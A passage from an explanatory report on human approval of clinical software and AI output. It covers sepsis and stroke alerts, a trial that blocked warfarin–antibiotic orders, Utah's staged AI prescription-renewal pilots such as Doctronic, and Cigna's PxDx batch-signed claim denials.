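Patients in the Catalan study still reached thrombectomy about 31 minutes sooner, apparently because the local hospitals began doing CT angiograms on 81% of transferred patients instead of 28%. Fewer patients therefore needed another scan on arrival. Olive-Gadea and colleagues had hoped that the software would reduce the need for those local angiograms. Triage software for brain haemorrhages has also been disappointing. A prospective study cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* found that it did not shorten radiologists' turnaround time.

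### Sepsis alerts and the three-hour comparison

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and treatment works better when it starts early. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses machine learning to detect signs of sepsis in patients' electronic records. It then prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss the alert. The design is still advisory-only because a clinician can treat sepsis without responding to the alert.

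Adams and colleagues studied TREWS across several hospitals and more than 590,000 patient encounters, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, correctly classes the work as a cohort study, because nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or a slow response. The first review nevertheless attributes the lower mortality to prompt action, and the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial.

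The difference matters because clinicians have reasons for answering some alerts quickly and others slowly. Sepsis is easy to confirm in a patient with a fever and an infected wound. It is harder to confirm in a patient with advanced cancer, low blood pressure and no fever, who is also more likely to die regardless of how anyone responds to the alert. An alert may also go unanswered because the ward is short of staff, in which case the patient's other care is probably late too.

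A hypothetical example shows how large this gap can be. Suppose 500 patients have clear sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while 500 others have confusing signs and a 20% risk. Suppose also that a faster response would not change either risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases but only 40% of the confusing ones.

| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Expected deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
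| Prompt confirmation | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Late or no confirmation | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

In this example, prompt confirmation appears to lower mortality by 4.2 percentage points but saves nobody. Researchers can partly correct for this bias by adjusting for age, blood pressure and other recorded measurements, but they can't adjust for whatever made the clinician hesitate if she never wrote it down. If clinicians instead rush to the sickest patients, the bias reverses, and the true benefit of speed is larger than the observed one.

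A randomised trial in Thailand, described in the same systematic review, provides better evidence that alerts speed up care. In the group with a machine-learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. This doesn't show how much harm an hour's delay in answering an alert does. To find out, a hospital could send every alert as usual and have a nurse phone the doctor about a random half of those that go unanswered for 15 minutes. If the calls led to faster treatment and fewer deaths, that would show that the delay causes harm.

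A fast alert also helps little if it is usually wrong or comes after the clinician already suspects sepsis. Independent researchers found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic detected only 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. With an approval gate, clinicians would have had to review about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. According to the commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when using only data from before the clinician ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

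### The trial that blocked two drugs

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Ordering software has warned about this combination for years, but doctors have often dismissed the warning.

In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stricter design. According to Penn Medicine, this "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this block or to the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened. They defined success as the clinician not reordering the drug within 10 minutes of the alert.

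Clinicians dropped the order in 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block, and in 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the existing arrangement. At the lower rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 blocked orders, so the block stopped roughly 85 more.

After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the block group had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving patients without it would be unethical.

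That is about one known delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. It is hard to judge whether this was a bad trade, because the fact that nobody repeated an order within 10 minutes does not show that the block prevented a bleed. Some of the 85 orders may have been for patients who needed both drugs and whose delay nobody noticed, while the block may have saved other patients from a serious haemorrhage.

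The trial involved no AI. A fixed rule blocked orders that clinicians had written themselves, so the trial is evidence about the harm of blocking orders, not about how well clinicians review AI drafts. Even that harm may be different with an approval gate, because a doctor can still order an antibiotic herself while the AI's draft awaits her approval. Delay is most dangerous when she relies on the software to start treatment and hasn't thought of the treatment herself.

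Later research doesn't suggest that blocks are generally harmful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It notes the four delays as an exception and cites a hospital where surgical infections rose after an alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics. The rule itself may have been the problem there. If so, making it harder to override would have made matters worse.

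### What an override rate leaves out

The Philadelphia comparison group shows how weak a dismissible warning can be. Its clinicians reordered the drug after 128 of 148 alerts, an override rate of 86%. Strom called the interaction one of the very few "that have been shown to matter". The block halved the override rate to 43%.

Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. Penn Medicine estimated that about 300 of its patients a year received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A hospital can't tell from an 86% override rate alone whether its doctors are careless or the alert is too crude. Someone has to review a sample of the overridden alerts, as the Kenyan physicians did with Penda's red results.

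In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe a design between a dismissible warning and a block. Physicians at their hospital in Japan could override an alert by typing a password, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking it away. The extra effort makes sense for a few dangerous combinations, but if physicians had to do it 30 times a day, they would soon type the password without reading the alert.

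### Deadlines, backup reviewers and defaults

A hospital that wants an approval gate on urgent output has to decide how long the output may wait, who approves it if the first reviewer doesn't respond, and what happens if nobody does. There is little direct evidence on these choices, but some arithmetic helps in setting the time limit.

Let *e* again be the share of outputs that are wrong and *c* the catch rate. Let *H* be the harm that one wrong output does if it takes effect, and *d* the harm that each minute of delay does to a patient whose output is right. Leaving aside correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, a wait of *t* minutes for review does more good than harm only if

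*e*·*c*·*H* > (1 − *e*)·*d*·*t*

The longest worthwhile wait is therefore *e*·*c*·*H* divided by (1 − *e*)·*d*.

In an invented example, a quarter of stroke alerts are false and a reviewer would catch 90% of those. If one false alarm does as much harm as delaying a real stroke patient by 4 minutes, review is worthwhile only if it takes no more than 1.2 minutes, which is too short for any radiologist to read the scan. If the software instead orders a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause bleeding in the brain, and a wrong order does as much harm as a 200-minute delay, review is worthwhile even if it takes up to an hour, with the same error and catch rates. This illustrates why the same hospital could sensibly send the alert immediately but hold the drug order until a clinician approves it.

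When the deadline passes, the software should send the case to someone else rather than release the output. Releasing it would count silence as approval, as the surgical centre in Illinois did, and the software would then be operating autonomously after a delay.

A backup reviewer helps a great deal if she is available. If the doctor on call answers 80% of requests within five minutes and the rest go to an equally reliable backup, one in 25 is still waiting after ten minutes. With a third such reviewer, fewer than one in 100 is still waiting after fifteen. These figures assume that the reviewers' delays are independent, but one cardiac arrest can occupy all three. Contacting everyone at once saves minutes, though each may assume that another has answered. The backup also needs the authority to sign, or she will have to find someone who has it.

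After the Philadelphia trial, Penn's hospitals relied on pharmacists to phone prescribers who ordered both drugs and ask whether the prescription should change. In the trial, these calls had stopped far fewer orders than the block, but a pharmacist can hear the reason for an exception and settle it in one conversation.

If nobody responds, the safest default depends on what is waiting. A radiologist will read a stroke scan even if no one sees the alert, but a draft held for approval has no such backup unless the hospital provides one. For example, an AI's draft to lower a metformin dose could appear as advice beside the kidney result while it waits, so that any doctor who opens the chart can act on it. Delay is more dangerous if the draft would stop warfarin in a patient who is bleeding. In such cases, a standing order could let a nurse hold the next dose and call a doctor.

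Another possibility is to act first and let a reviewer cancel. *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts* describes a heart-attack network that works this way, without AI. An alert activates the emergency team immediately, and a clinician who reviews the case remotely can call it off. Between 2022 and 2024, clinicians cancelled 665 of 2,259 alerts. In 28 of those 665 cases, the patient turned out to have a blocked artery. If every alert that went ahead was for a real blockage, clinicians wrongly cancelled 1.7% of the alerts for real blockages. The share is higher if some of the alerts that went ahead were false alarms.

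In return, the network avoided 637 emergency call-outs for patients without a blocked artery, and no patient with one had to wait for approval before the team set out. Acting before approval suits an alert because the team can turn back, but it would not suit the clot-dissolving drug, which can't be withdrawn once injected.

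## Utah's plan to phase out physician approval of AI prescriptions

Utah's AI prescribing pilots start with an approval gate, which the state plans to remove in stages. At first, a physician approves each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. Later, physicians review prescriptions only after release, and in the final phase they review only a sample. Most of the evidence so far comes from Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI has handled prescription renewals in the state since around the start of 2026.

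### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office runs a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which companies can test products that existing rules forbid or don't clearly allow. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can grant relief from those rules only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. For Doctronic, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

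The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, though it is still titled a draft. The division agreed not to penalise Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription under the agreed procedure. It extended similar protection to any clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, a doctor's name could therefore appear on a prescription that no doctor has read, much as physicians' names appeared under unread reports at the Hinsdale Surgical Center.

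Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must still obey federal law. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time. The first term therefore ended in late October 2026 unless the state extended it.

### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose that the 74-year-old woman who takes metformin lives in Utah and has no refills left. Metformin is on Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs, so she can ask the company's AI for a renewal, which costs $4. The agreement sets out these steps:

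1. The website tells her that she is dealing with an AI, how the company will use her data and how to complain to the state. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it turns her away with an email address for technical support.
3. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends her case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
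4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working and whether she has side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
6. In the first phase, a physician must approve the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
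7. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. If the woman's kidney function has declined and her dose needs to come down, the AI should escalate her case. Whether it does depends largely on what she tells it in step 4, because a prescription record doesn't include her blood results.

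### How many cases each phase covers

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, after they have gone to the pharmacy |

These numbers come from the signed agreement, but several published accounts give different ones. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Mondaq also counts by drug class. The agreement's requirement covers the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes. Its drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, blood thinners and mental health drugs, so counting by class would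 require advance approval for at least 2,250 patients.

Accounts of the later phases also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, physicians review every phase-two renewal, and sampling starts only in phase three. The office's director can amend the procedure in writing, but the state's April 2026 description still lists review of renewals soon after release in phase two and random sampling in phase three.

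That description is in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), which adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it can leave phase one. Reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself. The agreement lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the company must reach.

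Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and neither the state nor the company appears to have announced a move to phase two since. AI renewal of prescriptions without physician involvement is planned for later phases, though news reports have described it as already happening in Utah.

### What the first months of data show

In May 2026, Doctronic published results from the first five months, in which its own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the cases recommended for renewal, at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 69% of those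 escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

| Outcome | Per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this overly cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. That review could raise the figure by restoring correct renewals, but it couldn't catch wrong ones that the first physician had approved. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician who didn't know what the first had decided.

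Agreement between the AI and the physicians also doesn't establish that their decisions were correct, because the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If the woman on metformin didn't know about her kidney problem, neither the AI nor the physician would learn of it from her answers. If Doctronic's physicians missed about two thirds of inappropriate renewals, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did with wrong drafts, the 3% that neither approved would imply that about 9% were actually inappropriate. The true rate could also be below 3% if the physicians were sometimes too strict.

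The nine overly cautious escalations also matter, because each takes up a physician's time and makes a patient wait. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That is reasonable, but the earlier reviews would then apply to an older version of the system. Physicians would need to check a new set of cases to see whether the adjusted AI approves renewals that the old one would have escalated.

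Later figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarises the October report by the Utah radio station KUER. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern.

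Fewer than 600 renewals from 2,317 requests is a rate of at most 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier data. The two rates probably have different denominators. Some requests may never have reached a recommendation because the patient abandoned them, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, 600 renewals would mean it assessed about 830 cases and roughly 1,500 requests ended earlier.

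The 13 safety flags make up at least about 2% of renewals, which fits the earlier finding that neither physician approved 3%. In phase one, a physician can stop such a renewal. If the rate stayed at 2% in phase two, about 20 of the next 1,000 patients, with one renewal each, would receive a renewal that two physicians would have refused. The physicians might find all 20 afterwards, but some patients would already have taken the drug.

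About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the reported disagreements between the AI and physicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risks. The office also says an outside security test found potential weaknesses when people deliberately try to misuse the system.

The company and the state have called the results promising, but the state has started its own review of them, using ten volunteer clinicians.

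### What 250 cases without an error would prove

Even an error-free phase one would leave much uncertainty about the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce one only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

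The rule holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *c* of errors, the limit rises to about 3/(*n*·*c*). The last column of the table again uses *c* = 1/3.

| Cases reviewed with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch every error | If reviewers catch one third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

An error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug. Renewing an allergy tablet needlessly will rarely hurt anyone, but renewing a blood thinner for a patient with internal bleeding could be fatal.

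The agreement Utah signed counts the 250 patients in phase one across all drugs. Some press reports described 250 patients per drug class, which would be a safer design. With about 190 drugs, the average drug would have little more than one patient in phase one, and some would have none. If ten of the 250 patients renewed a blood thinner and all ten renewals were sound, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

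The rule also depends on later patients resembling earlier ones. People who try an AI prescription service in its first months may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later users, and the company plans to add drugs to the list.

### What a 10% sample would miss

In phase three, physicians would review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. If the service handled 2,000 renewals a month by then and one in 500 were dangerous, there would be four dangerous renewals a month. A random 10% sample would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample would have less than a one in five chance.

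The sample would eventually include a dangerous renewal, but this could take months. A 10% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one after about 29 have occurred, which takes a little over seven months in this example. A 5% sample needs about 59, which takes nearly 15 months. If the reviewers recognise only a third of the dangerous renewals they see, even a 10% sample needs 89 for the same chance of catching one. That takes about 22 months, which is longer than the pilot's original term.

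Sampling can reasonably estimate how often fairly common errors occur. It offers almost no protection to individual patients, because at least nine out of ten renewals get no review and the rest are reviewed too late to stop the first dose. In phase three, patients and pharmacists can still ask for a physician, and a language model still checks every conversation for problems. But this second model receives the same patient answers as the first, so it can't supply a missing blood result either.

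The state could make better use of the same number of reviews by sampling riskier drugs at a higher rate. In the example, a 10% sample means 200 reviews a month. If 100 of the 2,000 renewals were for blood thinners, physicians could review all 100 and spend the other 100 reviews on a random sample of the rest, about 5%. Physicians would have to review the blood thinner renewals before release to protect those patients as well as count the errors.

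### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the Division of Professional Licensing, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that refills require physician authorization because each one calls for a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen, a national consumer group, supported the call for suspension.

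The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. The reply fairly answers the demand for immediate suspension, but it does not justify phases two and three, in which no physician approves the renewal first.

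Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued for those phases in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office pointed out that ordinary renewals often get little individual review. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people whose records they have never seen, and pharmacists in most states can dispense an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. On this view, the AI should have to match the care patients actually get.

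That is the right comparison if it is accurate, but the office concedes that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. The argument also weakens the state's own evidence, because if doctors often approve renewals with little thought, Doctronic's doctors may have reviewed the AI's recommendations the same way, and their agreement doesn't prove that the renewals were safe. The office also accepts both that emergency doctors and local pharmacists have information that an online chat lacks and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's patients have.

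Speaking for himself, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave the Associated Press a practical reason for requiring a visit: when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. A study could measure how often this happens by giving a random sample of Doctronic's patients a full appointment soon after their renewal and counting how many leave with a different prescription. Few changes would support the state, while many would support the board's view that renewals without a visit leave patients on the wrong treatment, whoever approves them.

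The case for the pilot also depends on what happens to patients who can't get a renewal. The office cites estimates that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But the 125,000 deaths include people who stop because of side effects, forget their pills or can't afford them, and a faster renewal would help few of them. Utah pharmacists can already give many patients an emergency supply, often for 30 days. The state has acknowledged that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it plans to measure in later phases.

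In response to the dispute, the state and the board have set up a joint working group, and the state has dropped two drugs from the pilot's list.

### Blood results and the limits of confidence

Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, in an August 2026 critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found nothing in public materials to show that the system can read a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The list nevertheless includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, and patients need blood tests to use either safely.

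The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued in its memorandum that the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which names metformin as a drug for which kidney tests are relevant and proposes new requirements for several drugs still on the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, would need current blood results on file and would see a physician at about day 90. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

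For everyone else, the office decided against requiring access to health records, because roughly a fifth of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both. This may produce useful data on why people refuse, but it lets the patients with the least complete records keep using the service without sharing them.

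Escalating cases when the AI is uncertain doesn't solve this problem. A well-calibrated AI is right in about 98% of the cases in which it is 98% confident. Suppose that 1,000 metformin patients all give reassuring answers, but 20 of them have kidney damage that they don't know about. Without a blood test, the AI can't distinguish those 20 from the rest, so a perfectly calibrated AI would be 98% confident in every renewal. If the rule is to escalate below 95%, it would renew all 1,000 prescriptions, including the 20 dangerous ones. A threshold above 98% would send all 1,000 to a physician.

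### Federal law and who answers for a mistake

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority. The company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission. "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side," Oskowitz said. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot's federal standing therefore depends on the agency's current restraint, which could change.

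Responsibility for a mistake is also less clear than in an ordinary practice, where the patient knows to complain about the physician who wrongly renewed the drug. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that responsibility for an automated renewal could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms included a clause that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The agreement also exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, which could make it harder for an injured patient to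 show what went wrong.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let an AI app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, a step beyond renewing prescriptions that doctors had written. The patient photographs her face from five angles and enters her medical history. The software scores how severe the acne is, chooses among eight creams and other topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

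HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three phases in Utah's plan. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions in weekly batches after the AI has sent them. After that, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has to meet numerical conditions to advance. In the first phase, two physicians review each prescription, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must refer to a physician every patient who doesn't qualify for the drug.

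Clear conditions make it harder for a company or a regulator to rationalize moving to the next phase. But 100 patients is a small sample. If the AI and the physicians agree in exactly 95 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 11%. The second condition is weaker than it sounds because it tests only patients who don't qualify. If five of the 100 don't qualify and the AI refers all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients.

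The result could also depend on how reviewers count agreement. Doctronic would fail a 95% test with its 91% if only the first physician's judgement counted, but pass with its 97% if either physician's approval were enough. When two physicians review each case, the safer rule is to count agreement only if both independently approve the prescription.

Acne is a sensible condition for trying AI prescriptions without physician approval. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, called it "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), and Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Using the wrong cream for a week will usually do a patient little harm, but so will waiting a few days for a physician's approval, so the main benefit of removing the gate is lower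 cost. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300. The greater medical risk may be that the app mistakes another skin disease for acne, which can't happen with a renewal because a clinician has already made the diagnosis.

Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

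### The other pilots

Utah approved two more companies in October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults with long-term conditions, much as Doctronic does, and will also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Its first list has about 148 medicines, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state sorted the medicines by risk and asked for clearer liability terms and better access to health records, all of which address complaints about Doctronic.

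Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor physiotherapy for women with incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. The software will assign a diagnosis code based on a questionnaire and draft home exercises. Licensed physical therapists will review the plans at first. Both companies need the state's written approval before they can reduce human review.

An earlier agreement, from April, lets Legion Health's chatbot renew a limited set of psychiatric drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes a similarly staged review. The state justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of care. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health services. Missing information may be a particular problem for psychiatric renewals.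 The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's own memorandum gives the example of a patient on an antidepressant who doesn't mention a later diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

In the October pilots, outside evaluators will also judge independently whether each product is safe and useful. For Doctronic's first five months, the company's own physicians made that judgement.

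## Physician sign-off on algorithmic insurance denials

Health insurers employ the physicians who sign their refusals, much as Doctronic employs the physicians who approve its prescriptions. The insurers' physicians, called medical directors, decide whether a treatment was "medically necessary", the usual condition for payment. Software often makes the first assessment, and the insurer can automatically pay a claim that meets its criteria. Many US states require a doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds before it goes out, so the approval gate applies only to refusals.

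The one-sided gate makes sense because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care, whereas a wrong payment costs the insurer money. Suppose the 74-year-old woman who takes metformin breaks her hip and goes from hospital to a nursing facility to learn to walk again. Software predicts that she will need 17 days, and her insurer stops paying on day 18. She can stay, but if the bed costs $400 a day, another month would cost her $12,000. If she goes home because she can't pay and wins her appeal six weeks later, she will still have missed six weeks of therapy.

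### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the billing code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the combination is on Cigna's list of accepted pairings, Cigna pays the claim. If not, a medical director has to sign the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents and former employees, that Cigna's medical directors signed algorithmic denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said it took 10 seconds to process 50 claims. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

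Signing 300,000 refusals takes about 100 hours at about 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, enough to occupy about 60 doctors full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped develop the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

The cost of review had protected patients from refusals of small claims. Processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to contest it. Batch signing removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than the ordinary cost of processing one, so the refusals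 would save money only if doctors spent very little time on them.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, and the test confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor had at least given a reason specific to the patient, but it was a bad one, so slower review alone would not have gotten this claim paid.

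### Cigna's reply and the court's ruling

Cigna disputes much of this account. The company says on its page about the process that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review the rest. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code. The check happens after treatment, so it can't stop the patient from getting the test or procedure, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient if the claim is refused. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company describes the doctor's step as individual review, with at most 50 claims sent at a time.

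In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx involves artificial intelligence or even an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A list of matching codes is much simpler than a language model, but this makes little difference to the approval gate, because a doctor who signs without looking does not check the output of either.

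The lawsuit is a proposed class action in California, in which a few patients seek to represent everyone affected. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), because letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language.

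The ruling establishes what the promise means, but not that Cigna broke it. At this stage of a case, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Cigna denies the allegation about 1.2-second reviews, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

The court also ruled for Cigna on several points. Three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had not handled their claims. The court dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to the treatment. A patient can therefore have a good argument that nobody reviewed her claim properly and still fail to show that the insurer owed her the money.

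By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained in the case, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases are sharing witnesses.

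### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

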